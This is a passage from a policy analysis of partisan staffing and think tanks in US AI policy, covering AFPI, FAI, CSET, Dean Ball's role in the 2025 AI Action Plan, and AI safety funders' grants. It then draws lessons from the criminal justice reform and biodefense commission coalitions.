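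The Democratic offices have 14 applicants for each job, while the Republican offices have fewer than one. At least one Republican job therefore stays empty even if all nine right-leaning applicants are excellent.

If one applicant in five is good enough to hire, whatever their politics, there are 28 strong candidates for the ten Democratic jobs and about two for the ten Republican jobs. The programme then makes ten Democratic placements and two Republican ones, or 83% Democratic, even though both parties offered the same number of jobs and nobody running the programme favoured either side. About 13% of such pools would have no strong right-leaning candidate.

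The outcome changes quickly if Republican offices are less strict:

| Whom Republican offices accept | Applicants | Strong applicants | Republican jobs filled, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning only | 9 | about 2 | 2 |
| Right-leaning and libertarian | 24 | about 5 | 5 |
| Right-leaning, libertarian and centrist | 48 | about 10 | 10 |

A programme could therefore achieve balanced placements either by finding more conservatives or by persuading Republican offices to accept centrists and libertarians. At the same success rate, finding ten strong conservatives would take 50 right-leaning applicants, 41 more than the pool contains. Persuading offices may be easier, but centrists and libertarians could find it harder to get promoted in a party where loyalty matters at every step.

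The assumptions are crude, since real applicants also differ in citizenship, experience and willingness to live in Washington, and offices weigh skill against politics. Horizon's record of nine Republican and six Democratic placements is far from ten to two. Either its fellows are much more conservative than this pool or, as seems more likely, Republican offices accept free fellows they would not hire.

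### What changes in January 2027

Committee jobs will change hands most. In the House, the minority normally gets about a third of a committee's staff, so on a committee with 60 staff, Democrats would go from 20 jobs to 40 and Republicans from 40 to 20. Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024 and 237 in 2026, and each member can employ up to 18 permanent staff, so up to 396 jobs in personal offices will also move from Republicans to Democrats.

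A mostly left-leaning pool of AI specialists has an easier time finding work when more of the jobs are Democratic. In the worked example, if two-thirds of the 20 jobs were Democratic, Democrats would fill all 13 of theirs, while Republicans would still fill only two of seven because too few Republican candidates were available. Democrats would then make up 13 of the 15 placements, or 87%, and the programme would look even more partisan although it had changed nothing.

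The example leaves out the Republicans who lose their jobs. Some will go to lobbying firms or to think tanks that employ former officials, and others will seek the remaining Republican posts. A conservative newcomer to AI policy will have to compete with people who have years of experience and good references. Offices may still want the newcomer's technical knowledge, but a permanent job will be harder to get than it was in 2025.

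Republicans will control executive branch appointments until January 2029, so the personnel office can keep checking donations. But nominees for posts that require Senate confirmation will also need at least four Democratic votes, since there are 46 Republican senators and the vice president can break a tie. Democratic leaders can also decline to schedule a vote. An AI specialist whom both parties trust will therefore be more valuable as a nominee for those posts than at any time since Trump returned to office. The White House has no new reason to look beyond its own party for the other 2,750 or so political posts, which don't go through the Senate.

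## Think tanks as a reserve of staff for the party out of power

When a party loses an election, many of its policy experts lose their government jobs, and the party will want them back if it wins the next one. Think tanks aligned with the party employ some of them in the meantime. Donors pay their salaries, and the experts write policy that officials could use immediately, such as draft bills and executive orders. The think tanks also keep lists of people who could fill government posts. If the party wins, they hand over the drafts and lists, and some of their staff join the new administration. Groups such as American Moment look for newcomers, whereas these think tanks mostly retain experienced people.

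A reserve of staff mainly helps a new president fill posts quickly. Brookings' *Assessing President Trump's second-term staffing record* (2026) compares Trump's two transitions. The America First Policy Institute, the Center for Renewing America and the Heritage Foundation had spent years preparing for the second. Trump announced 163 appointments before his second inauguration, compared with 72 before his first. He then made 289 nominations in the first quarter of 2025, more than six times as many as in the same part of his first term. The institutes' preparation doesn't explain the whole increase, because by 2024 Trump had already been president once and knew far more candidates.

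### Three earlier institutes

The Heritage Foundation set the pattern in January 1981 with *Mandate for Leadership*, a book of more than 1,000 pages that gave the incoming Reagan administration proposals for most of the government. Several contributors took jobs in the administration. By Heritage's own count, Reagan's officials adopted or started on about 60% of the proposals within a year, but Reagan would have pursued many of the same policies without the book.

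Democrats built a similar think tank two decades later. John Podesta, Bill Clinton's last chief of staff, founded the Center for American Progress in 2003, when Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress. He co-chaired Barack Obama's transition in 2008, and Melody Barnes, who had run the think tank's policy work, became head of Obama's Domestic Policy Council.

Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, two former Clinton defence officials, founded the smaller Center for a New American Security in 2007. By mid-2009 Flournoy was running policy at the Pentagon and Campbell was the State Department's senior official for East Asia. The center is probably the closest model for AI policy, because it covered one field and needed only a few well-placed people to have influence.

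### The America First Policy Institute

Linda McMahon, Larry Kudlow and Brooke Rollins, all former Trump officials, founded the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) in 2021. By August 2024 it claimed to have nearly 200 policy experts, including nine former Cabinet members (Waldman and Bravender, 2024, *Inside the other think tank orbiting Trump world*). Its revenue grew from almost $15 million in 2021 to roughly $30 million in 2023.

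AFPI drafted a lot of policy, though it is hard to say how much. Rollins told an audience in April 2024 that 298 executive orders were ready for the next president's first day. Four months later, Waldman and Bravender quoted lower figures from the institute's website, with more than 50 orders begun and another 100 in development.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) has a much clearer record of placing people in government. McMahon became education secretary and Rollins agriculture secretary. AFPI's *About America First* also lists Pam Bondi, Lee Zeldin, Scott Turner, Doug Collins and Kevin Hassett among its former leaders. ABC News' *How Trump's 'cabinet in waiting' has lived up to its reputation* (2025) found from financial disclosures available by mid-January that AFPI had paid incoming officials a total of nearly $2.6 million in recent years. Rollins earned more than $1 million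 of that in 2024, and Bondi reported $520,000.

AFPI did much less on AI. In July 2024 a draft executive order circulated among Trump's allies, with a section headed "Make America First in AI". The draft proposed "Manhattan Projects" for military technology, a review of burdensome regulations and "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models. AFPI employees had worked on it, according to an unnamed source cited in The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024). An AFPI spokeswoman said the document did not represent the institute's official position and was one of thousands of policy ideas it received each month.

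The administration later followed the draft's deregulatory proposals but not its proposal for industry-led evaluation, since the Commerce Department kept its own testing centre. The party platform had already called for repealing Biden's order. The draft is therefore weak evidence that AFPI shaped AI policy in 2025, even if AFPI employees wrote much of the draft.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), Trump's most loyal think tank, got a dedicated AI team only in October 2025, nine months after he returned to office. *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) names Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, as chair and Yusuf Mahmood, who graduated from Harvard Law School that year, as policy director. AFPI hired Mahmood from the existing AI policy field. He had been a law clerk working on AI for Senator Todd Young and had worked part-time at RAND, a large policy research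 organisation whose chief executive is a former Biden official.

The team's positions leave some room for policy on AI risk. In *An America First Federal AI Framework*, the America First Policy Institute wants a federal standard to include protections such as child safety and transparency, which it distinguishes from state rules it considers ideological. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that let national security agencies test the most powerful models if developers agreed. Mahmood (2026) praised the order in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*.

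AFPI's AI team began as outside support for a sitting administration, not as preparation by a party out of power. It will become a reserve of staff if Republicans lose the White House in 2028, or sooner for congressional Republicans, whose committee staffs shrink in January 2027.

### Who got the AI jobs in 2025

The Cabinet members from AFPI ran departments such as Education and Agriculture, while the main AI posts went to people with other backgrounds. David Sacks came from venture capital. Michael Kratsios, who took over the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), had worked on technology in Trump's first term. Fortune's *Peter Thiel’s deep state* (2025) argues that the investor Peter Thiel's network was staffing the administration, and calls that network the common thread in Trump's technology team.

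An investor's contacts can evidently do the same job as a think tank's candidate list, and for AI they seem to have done it better. But they don't supply written policy or people who know how agencies work. In his December 2024 conversation with Lee and Ball, Jon Askonas predicted that the technology investors would have a lot of influence inside the White House but would be less effective once a matter reached the agencies or Congress. He said they still had to build "the underlying apparatus" of allies in Washington, and he thought they were badly underestimating how specialised the work was.

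Askonas had a stake in that argument because he was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), one of the institutes that could supply the apparatus.

### The Foundation for American Innovation and Dean Ball

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) works on technology and government reform, and is much more specialized than AFPI. Its *Quarterly Update Q1 2025* (2025) reports that the technology publication The Information had listed FAI among the think tanks that matter most to the industry, and quotes the publication as saying that FAI planned to keep attacking the red tape it blamed for slowing the construction of data centres. FAI has also done policy research and advocacy on AI safety. Dean Ball is its best-known link to the executive branch.

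Ball had worked for several right-leaning institutes, including the Hoover Institution and the Manhattan Institute. In early 2025 he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and wrote the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He joined OSTP as senior policy adviser on AI in mid-April, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, and Ball announced his departure on 11 August.

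His case allows an unusually direct comparison, because he had set out his views in Hyperdimensional just after the 2024 election.

| What Ball favoured in November 2024 | What the AI Action Plan recommended in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Stop basing policy on the NIST risk framework and its broad social aims | Remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework |
| Study major risks scientifically, including interpretability (how models work inside) and alignment | Fund research on interpretability, control and robustness |
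| Hire good technical staff and work with the leading AI companies on major risks | Have the Commerce Department's centre evaluate the most powerful models for national security risks, together with their developers |
| Support open-source AI for its strategic value to the United States | Encourage open-source and open-weight models |
| Hold off on strict regulation, because catastrophic risk is still mostly theoretical | Find and remove regulations that hinder AI development |

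The match is close, but it doesn't show how much of the plan came from Ball. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) says that he played a key role in drafting the plan, while Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* calls him its primary author. An administration also hires people who already agree with it. The item in the last row would surely have been in the plan without him, since Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) describes it as continuing a deregulatory policy that Trump began when he took office. Ball's influence is more plausible in the second and third rows, because Askonas had ranked AI safety well down a senior Republican's list of AI threats, and few other people close to the administration were asking for alignment research.

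Those items were also a small part of a plan mostly about growth. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* summarizes the plan's strategic premise as that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. The plan went against the spirit of Ball's essay on one point. He had complained that Democrats attached cultural causes to every technical question, but the plan included a cultural cause of the right, an instruction that agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias.

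After leaving government, Ball returned to FAI as a senior fellow, and in October 2025 AFPI announced that he would also be a visiting fellow there. He then announced he would join OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a team advising its leadership on policy for the most advanced AI. So Republican institutes got back the official with the most relevant experience but kept him for less than a year. A think tank that wants to keep AI specialists until the next election has to compete with companies that can pay far more.

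### Where Biden's AI officials came from

Biden's AI staff came partly from an institute with no party affiliation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown was set up to study technology and national security, and the founder of the Horizon Fellowship also worked there. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, and Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on chip exports to China.

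Buchanan worked for the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which also covers fellows in congressional offices. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university each month.

CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. AFPI raised about $68 million from all its donors in its first three years. By that measure, AI safety's largest funder had paid for a bigger reserve of experts than Trump's allies had, although CSET covered only technology, while AFPI worked on issues ranging from farming to immigration.

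The experts went to a Democratic administration partly because CSET opened under Trump and the next administration to need new staff was Biden's. If Trump had been re-elected in 2020, he might have hired some of the same people, particularly those who wanted to limit China's access to chips.

The arrangement later drew Republican criticism. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that such staff might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and he named Dustin Moskovitz. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner notes that donors often support people who already agree with them, so the funding link doesn't show that anyone took instructions. But CSET's dependence on one donor made the suspicion easy to raise,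 even about export controls that many Republicans supported.

### Where they went, and who is available to Democrats now

After January 2025, the Democrats' technology officials spread out across universities and think tanks rather than gathering at a single institute. Matheny had already left to run RAND. Elizabeth Wilkins, former chief of staff to the antitrust regulator Lina Khan, became president of the progressive Roosevelt Institute, as Axios (2025) reported in January. A month later, Axios (2025) reported that Elham Tabassi was joining Brookings. She had led the work on the NIST risk framework as a career civil servant, not a party appointee.

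Others went to universities. Asad Ramzanali had been chief of staff at Biden's OSTP and now directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, according to ProMarket's *Asad Ramzanali*. Erie Meyer and Stephanie Nguyen, who had been the chief technologists of two consumer protection agencies, went to Georgetown Law. In June 2025, Georgetown and the Federation of American Scientists announced fellowships for nine people with recent federal experience (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025). The Knight Foundation funded the fellowships, which were for nonpartisan research.

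Democrats started building something closer to AFPI only in July 2026. The American Innovation Policy Forum, founded by the former communications official Alex Roark, has a council of former Obama and Biden officials, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). It planned to hold listening sessions around the country and have its fellows brief lawmakers from the autumn. It aims to shape the party's position on AI ahead of 2028. Roark's main example was a Utah data centre that met local opposition, though he also wants a national framework for AI regulation.

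The new Democratic committee chairs therefore have people to call on, but few of them may be specialists in catastrophic risk. Wilkins, Meyer and Nguyen come from competition and consumer protection. Tabassi knows how to write testing standards. Ramzanali is probably the best fit for committee work, since he spent four years on Capitol Hill before joining the White House, including time as a legislative fellow for Senator Schatz and then as legislative director for Representative Anna Eshoo. People this senior are more likely to testify and advise than to take an ordinary staff job. If the chairs want someone to draft rules on dangerous capabilities, they may have to look to CSET, RAND or a fellowship, none of which is a Democratic institution.

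### Loyalty, donors and the president's choice

Trump made appointments quickly in 2025, but he withdrew 54 nominations in the first year of his second term, about 12% of the total and nearly four times as many as Biden had. Brookings blames poor vetting by the White House personnel office and says Trump's team valued loyalty above everything else. Turnover among his most senior staff fell from more than a third in 2017 to just under 30% in 2025, and Brookings suggests that a more like-minded staff may be one reason.

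Brookings did not measure expertise, so its figures can't show that loyal appointees knew less about their jobs. Ball's appointment suggests that technical posts left a little more room for disagreement. Before joining the White House, he had written that a staffing memo would have been "an existential threat" to the AI Safety Institute because nearly all its staff were on probation, FedScoop reported when he was hired. The administration took him anyway, although his views suited it in nearly every other respect.

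Institutes on both sides depend on a few donors. Almost a third of AFPI's revenue in 2022 came from a single source, which the institute does not name, while CSET disclosed who funded it. An institute can close if a large donor loses interest, so its experts may avoid conclusions the donor would dislike.

Presidents can also ignore an institute's work, or seem to. Heritage spent two years on Project 2025, a 900-page successor to its 1981 book, with help from more than 100 conservative groups. Democrats made it a campaign issue, and Trump said he had "no idea who is behind it". He chose AFPI's McMahon, whose institute had published a vaguer plan of about 250 pages, to co-chair his transition. Newt Gingrich, who sat on AFPI's board, told Waldman and Bravender that its staff understood their job was to develop policies for Trump, not to sell him their own.

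Brookings counts Heritage among the three groups whose preparation Trump used, so the work was useful even though he had publicly rejected it as a candidate. But the episode gives institutes a reason to keep quiet about detailed plans. That is awkward for AI safety, where a useful proposal has to specify which models to test and what to test them for.

### Have AI safety funders supported both sides?

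Open Philanthropy funded a right-leaning institute, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation* records a recommended grant of $552,500 for FAI's policy work on AI safety, apparently the June 2023 support that a later grant page mentions. The later grant was a $423,500 "exit grant", a final payment to help an organisation adjust to losing a funder. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) dates it to July 2024, four months before Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

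The two grants total $976,000, about 1% of what CSET received. That ratio exaggerates the political tilt, because CSET is a university centre, not a Democratic counterpart to FAI. Even so, the timing was bad, because a funder that wanted influence with whichever party won would have kept funding both at least until the election.

The grant pages don't explain the exit. Some people in the AI safety community believed that Moskovitz, a major Democratic donor, did not want his money associated with the right. *An update from Good Ventures*, a forum post relaying the foundation's decision, said the foundation planned to leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. In October 2025, Good Ventures became willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, case by case. That implies it had restricted such grants before, whatever the reason.

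Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy gave a different explanation for how little money went to the right. He wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that the funders advised by Open Philanthropy had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for right-of-centre groups working on catastrophic AI risk, but that years of searching had turned up only a few projects good enough to recommend.

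Both explanations can be true, and the problems they describe reinforce each other. People are less likely to start a group if they doubt its main funder's commitment, and a funder that sees few groups concludes that there is little to fund. The exit from FAI can't have helped, since FAI already existed, had Republican contacts and had received money for this purpose.

The Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* (2025) records a $1.7 million grant to FAI for a project on reforming the federal government, more than Open Philanthropy's two grants combined. The grant made FAI less dependent on any one donor, but it did not pay for work on AI safety.

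Funders who want Republican AI specialists in place for 2029 will have an unusual chance to hire them in early 2027, when many experienced committee staff lose their jobs. An institute would need funding before then, and a two-year commitment would last only until the next presidential inauguration.

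## Two earlier cross-party coalitions: criminal justice reform and biodefense

Think tanks can keep Republican AI specialists in Washington until 2029, but those specialists will have little influence unless Republican leaders want to reduce AI risk. Two earlier campaigns had a similar problem. One persuaded conservatives to help shrink a prison system that their party had spent decades expanding. It won 87 votes in the Senate, then lost some conservative support when murders rose. The other used a panel of former officials to press for better defences against pandemics and biological weapons. The panel has lasted twelve years but has had trouble getting the government to carry out its recommendations in full.

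### How Texas stopped building prisons

In 2005 Tom Craddick, the first Republican speaker of the Texas House in more than a century, put Jerry Madden, a conservative who was new to prison policy, in charge of the committee on prisons. Madden later told Congress that Craddick had instructed him not to build new prisons because they cost too much (Madden 2014). Madden's counterpart in the state senate was John Whitmire, a Democrat with long experience of prison policy who had once been the victim of an armed robbery in his garage.

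Texas expected to need 17,000 more prison beds by 2012, at a cost of $2 billion, according to the CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment in Texas*. The center, part of a nonpartisan association of state governments, analysed the state's records for its leaders. The number of people sent to prison for failing probation had risen 18% between 1997 and 2006, and more than 2,000 people were waiting for drug or mental health treatment. Madden and Whitmire concluded that the system itself was adding to the number of inmates.

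In 2007 some Texas legislators proposed spending $523 million on new prisons. The legislature rejected the plan and instead appropriated $241 million for treatment and other alternatives to prison, as Clarke (2009) reported in *Justice Reinvestment Initiative Eliminates Texas Prison Overcrowding*.

Ten years later, the conservative campaign group Right on Crime claimed that the reforms had saved or deferred about $3 billion and that Texas had closed four adult prisons while crime fell. The savings estimate depends on a forecast of how many prisons Texas would otherwise have built, and that forecast may have been too high. Crime was also falling in most other states, so the Texas record is only weak evidence that the reforms improved safety. It is good evidence that a state can stop building prisons without an obvious rise in crime.

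It mattered to conservatives elsewhere that the example came from Texas, because the state had no reputation for being soft on criminals. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, started Right on Crime in 2010 to promote the Texas approach in other states. Madden joined the group and travelled the country talking to legislators. South Carolina also passed a similar package in 2010.

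The campaign soon had support from several parts of the right. Almost ten years after the Texas vote, the leaders of four groups argued jointly for reform in *Conservatives Must Continue to Lead on Justice Reform*, by Brandon, Head and colleagues. The groups were Right on Crime; FreedomWorks, which campaigned for small government; the Faith and Freedom Coalition, which organised evangelical voters; and Americans for Tax Reform, which opposed tax increases.

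### How conservatives changed their position

In *Prison Break* (2016), the best-known account of this change, the political scientists David Dagan and Steven Teles argue that budget pressure after the recession was only a small part of it. They give more weight to Republicans' growing hostility to government, evangelicals' work with prisoners, and the fading value of "tough on crime" as a campaign message. They also argue that people with strong party loyalties change their positions when leaders of their own movement redefine what it stands for, and rarely because someone asks them to compromise or shows them what experts think.

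Dagan and Teles call this process "identity vouching", a term from the Yale law professor Dan Kahan. A respected member of a group assures the others that a new position fits the group's values, which makes it safe for them to look at the evidence. According to *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds*, Washington Monthly's 2016 review of the book, reformers spent about twenty years building the relationships that made this possible.

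Pat Nolan did much of that work. He came from a family that supported the police and joined a conservative youth movement in the 1960s. As a Republican legislator in California, he helped pass some of the country's harshest sentencing laws. In 1993 prosecutors charged him with corruption after an FBI sting, and he accepted a plea deal with a 33-month sentence. In prison he began writing to Chuck Colson, a former Nixon aide who had served time over Watergate and then founded Prison Fellowship, a Christian ministry. Prison Fellowship hired Nolan to run its policy work.

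Washington Monthly's *The Conservative War on Prisons* (2012), an earlier article by Dagan and Teles, describes how Nolan chose his issues. He began with the religious freedom of prisoners, after the Supreme Court struck down most of a law protecting it in 1997. Social conservatives disliked the idea of wardens keeping inmates from worship, and Congress passed a new law in 2000. He next worked on a bill to address prison rape, which both houses passed unanimously in 2003. Its main Senate sponsors were Ted Kennedy, one of the chamber's leading liberals, and Jeff Sessions, one of its most conservative members. Nolan then took up programmes to help released prisoners, where the moral case was less clear-cut. By that point conservatives had worked with him twice and trusted him not to draw them into supporting policies they opposed.

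Each group in the coalition supported reform for its own reasons. Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform argued that spending more on prisons, like spending more on schools, did not guarantee better results. Tony Perkins of the Family Research Council said that prisoners were "created in the image of God". Many liberals were more concerned about racial inequality and the number of people in prison. Dagan and Teles called the resulting agreement "the intersection of separate ideological tracks".

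The two sides also hid some of their cooperation. New America's *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration* says the conservative campaign quietly drew support from liberal sources. Dagan explained that the two sides had kept their contacts discreet until recently because working together openly could have damaged the activists' credibility with their own side.

A reviewer in Reason, a libertarian magazine, faulted Dagan and Teles's book for overlooking drug problems in Republican states. On this view, conservatives reconsidered harsh drug laws partly because those laws had begun to hurt people in their own communities. Another weakness is that Dagan and Teles studied a campaign that had worked, so they could not show how often the same method fails.

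In the book's own account of Texas, Craddick's instruction to Madden was about cost, which suggests that money mattered more than the book argues. Cost seems to explain why Texas acted when it did, while vouching may better explain why conservatives in other states took Texas as a model. An AI campaign could not count on similar budget pressure, because no legislature has to set aside money every two years for the cost of failing to reduce AI risk.

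### The First Step Act

Donald Trump ran for president in 2016 as a law-and-order candidate. In February 2017, Dagan and Teles reassessed the reformers' prospects under him in a talk at Georgetown University called *Still Right on Crime*. Less than two years later, Trump signed the largest federal criminal justice reform in decades.

Several conservatives with influence among other conservatives made this possible. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, worked for the bill inside the White House, according to Axios' *Senate easily passes Trump-backed criminal justice reform bill* (2018). John Cornyn of Texas, the second-ranking Senate Republican, had pursued prison reform session after session, according to The Texas Tribune's *Cornyn's push for federal prison reform helps First Step Act clear U.S. Senate* (2018). Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, had once opposed reform but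 became one of the bill's main authors.

The House passed an early version of the bill by 360 to 59 in May 2018. Madden and Deason (2018) pointed out in the Houston Chronicle that every Texas Republican in the House voted for it. The Senate passed a revised bill by 87 to 12 on 18 December. Baptist Press reported that every Democrat supported it and that 13 Republicans opposed it or did not vote. The other 38 Republican senators voted for it.

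The act created programmes to reduce reoffending and let some prisoners earn earlier release. It shortened certain sentences and allowed people serving time for crack cocaine offences to ask a court to reduce theirs. It applied only to federal prisons, which hold a small minority of American prisoners.

Supporters also had to narrow the bill to get it through. Reason's *Senate Passes White House-Backed Criminal Justice Bill by Wide Margin* describes repeated rewrites and many exceptions to win support from law enforcement. The first of the letters Grassley later entered in the Congressional Record's *First Step Act* (2018) came from the Fraternal Order of Police, the largest police union. On the left, the head of The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a large civil rights coalition, called the bill "an important, but modest step forward" in *ACLU and The Leadership Conference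 on Senate Passage of FIRST STEP Act* (2018).

A group of conservatives led by Tom Cotton fought the bill to the end. They warned that it would release violent criminals and endanger the re-election of every senator who voted for it, HuffPost reported. The warning had little effect in 2018, when crime had been falling for years.

### What happened when crime came back as an issue

Murders in the United States rose by nearly 30% in 2020. That year, protests followed the police killing of George Floyd, and some activists on the left called for defunding the police. Republicans again made crime a major campaign theme, especially in the 2022 midterms. Conservative reformers had promised to reduce the number of prisoners without increasing crime, and this became much harder to argue, even though murders also rose in places that had made no reforms.

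Ron DeSantis voted for the House version of the First Step Act as a congressman, but when he ran for president in 2023 he called it a "jailbreak bill" and said he would ask Congress to repeal it. Louisiana passed a reform package in 2017, under a Democratic governor and a Republican legislature. In 2024, after a Republican won the governorship, the state abolished parole for nearly everyone convicted of future crimes. FreedomWorks closed the same year, and its president said that Trump had divided its supporters.

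Trump has acted inconsistently on criminal justice. He advertised the First Step Act in his 2020 campaign, and in 2025 he made Alice Johnson, whose life sentence for a drug offence he had commuted, his adviser on pardons. But that year he also sent the National Guard into Washington to fight crime and pressed cities to end cashless bail. The act has survived, but what remains of the coalition seems better placed to defend it than to pass a similar law.

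Some people doubted from the start that conservative support would last. Peter Moskos, a criminologist and former police officer, wrote in Cato Unbound's *The Politics of Prison* (2016) that Republicans had seemed interested in reducing prison numbers only "for a brief while". He was responding to Teles, who had argued that conservatives with secure power would feel free to judge prisons on cost and morality because they no longer needed crime as an issue to use against liberals. The First Step Act supports Teles's argument, since it passed while Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress, but full Republican control in Louisiana led to tougher laws, which supports Moskos's doubts.

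The Marshall Project's *How the Right Got Religion on Justice* (2015) quoted Dagan and Teles's judgement that cutting back prisons was becoming as orthodox on the right as building them had been. That now looks too optimistic. Reform had become respectable among conservatives, but many politicians who supported it dropped it once opposing it could win votes again.

### The biodefense commission

The biodefense campaign began with the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, which started work in 2014 and was later renamed the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Its chairs were Joseph Lieberman, a former senator who had been the Democrats' vice-presidential candidate before becoming an independent, and Tom Ridge, a Republican and the first secretary of homeland security. The other members were Tom Daschle, a former leader of the Senate Democrats; Donna Shalala, Clinton's health secretary; James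 Greenwood, a former Republican congressman who ran the biotechnology industry's trade association; and Kenneth Wainstein, a homeland security adviser to George W. Bush.

The panel almost ran out of money. By February 2015 it had held two of its four planned meetings and raised about $125,000. All of its early funding came from the biodefense industry. Open Philanthropy then gave $300,000, more than half of the expected budget of about $570,000. Panel members' fees came to $196,000, nearly twice the amount for staff salaries, according to Open Philanthropy's account of the grant.

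That was the first of a series of grants. Open Philanthropy gave $1.3 million in 2016, $500,000 in 2017, $2.6 million in 2018, $2.97 million in 2020 and $1.35 million after that. In 2022 it gave another $5.2 million, and in the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's announcement (2022), Ridge called this support "absolutely critical" to the work. Two more grants worth $4.6 million followed, according to Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense*. The series totals about $18.8 million. Open Philanthropy, the leading funder of AI safety work, was therefore also the main source of money for a respected cross-party commission, and this doesn't seem to have made biodefense a partisan subject.

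The panel published its main report in October 2015, with 33 recommendations divided into 87 action items. It recommended putting the vice president in charge of biodefense, creating a White House council to coordinate the departments involved, and adopting a single national strategy. Open Philanthropy's *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense* describes the recommendations as practical and "largely uncontroversial".

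| What the commission proposed | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Put the vice president in charge | Neither Obama nor Trump agreed. Obama created a White House directorate for biodefense, Trump abolished it and Biden restored it. |
| Coordinate the departments from the White House | Trump set up a steering committee in 2018, but under the health secretary, who could not give orders to other departments. |
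| Write a national biodefense strategy | Congress required one, Trump published it in 2018 and Biden issued a new one in 2022. |
| Show all biodefense spending in one place | The White House budget office published an overview in 2022 and 2023. |
| Start an "Apollo Program" to end pandemics | Biden's 2021 pandemic plan drew on the idea, according to the commission. |

The strategy is the panel's clearest success. By the summer of 2016, bills in both houses contained language matching the panel's proposals. Lieberman publicly urged Congress to keep the strategy in the annual defence bill, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense Receives $1.3 Million Grant*, and the final law required a strategy. Open Philanthropy thought the panel deserved some credit because the bills followed its specific recommendations, but accepted that Congress might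 have passed something similar anyway.

The panel evidently also had influence through staff who moved into government. Its first director, Robert Kadlec, left in 2015 for a senior job on the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff. From 2017 he ran emergency preparedness at Trump's health department, and his office was later responsible for carrying out the strategy.

In 2015 the commission thought the government could carry out all its recommendations within five years. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021) lists 3 of the 87 action items as complete. The government had taken some action on 56, none on 22, and emergency action on 6 in response to COVID-19. The commission blamed the habit, shared by presidents of both parties, of creating White House posts during an outbreak and abolishing them afterwards.

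Its *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) lists 36 recommendations and 185 action items, more than twice as many action items as in 2015. Lieberman died in March 2024, shortly before the blueprint's publication, and Shalala replaced him as co-chair.

### The commission in 2025 and 2026

The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, managed the commission's money until September 2025, when the commission moved to the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) claimed that Trump's AI Action Plan had taken up proposals from one of its reports, but did not specify which ones. The plan does call for screening customers who order synthetic DNA, but many other biosecurity groups had asked for that too.

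The commission's members in 2025 included four former Republican officeholders and three Democratic ones. Raj Panjabi, who had worked on global health security in the Biden White House, joined in February 2026 (*Dr. Raj Panjabi takes on new role as commissioner*, 2026). Anna Eshoo, a former Democratic congresswoman who had worked on technology policy, had already joined.

In April 2026 the commission met at the University of Michigan, where speakers worried about recent cuts to research and global health programmes, according to the university's *National Biodefense Leaders Call for Coordination and Stable Public Health Support* (2026). In May it published *Promote the Antidote* (2026), a plan for reducing the risk from toxins. In June it planned a meeting on AI and biological weapons, with sessions for AI developers and the people who test their models, according to the Atlantic Council's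 *Pandora's prompt* (2026). The programme included the question of whether government and outside evaluators can see enough of the biological risks that AI systems may pose, so the commission already gives officials of both parties a place to discuss part of AI risk.

*Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, by a separate cross-party group (Friedrichs, Morrison and colleagues, 2026), lists "reversing the decline of the biodefense enterprise" among its priorities. If biodefense has declined, more than a decade of respected advice has not been enough to protect it.

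### Why a panel is different from a coalition

Commission members such as Ridge and Shalala speak for themselves. They can testify to a committee, get a meeting with a senior official and sign the same report, but they cannot promise a senator the support of evangelical voters or taxpayers' groups, as the prison coalition could. Norquist and Perkins had followers whom Republican politicians wanted to please, and the two men's support gave those politicians some protection against opponents who called them soft on crime.

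A panel also has to agree on one text, which favours proposals nobody strongly objects to, such as a strategy or a coordinating office. The prison groups had to agree only on a bill, and could give their own supporters quite different reasons to support it.

Panels also have advantages. They are cheap, they can draft detailed policy, and they can continue when one group's supporters lose interest. But a panel can meet for years with little effect. Former staff of the biodefense panel told Open Philanthropy that they hoped to do better than a 2011 cross-party report on biological threats, which seems to have changed little, by being more cooperative and proposing better policies. They did get a strategy, but the improvement seems to have been limited, judging by the commission's own count.

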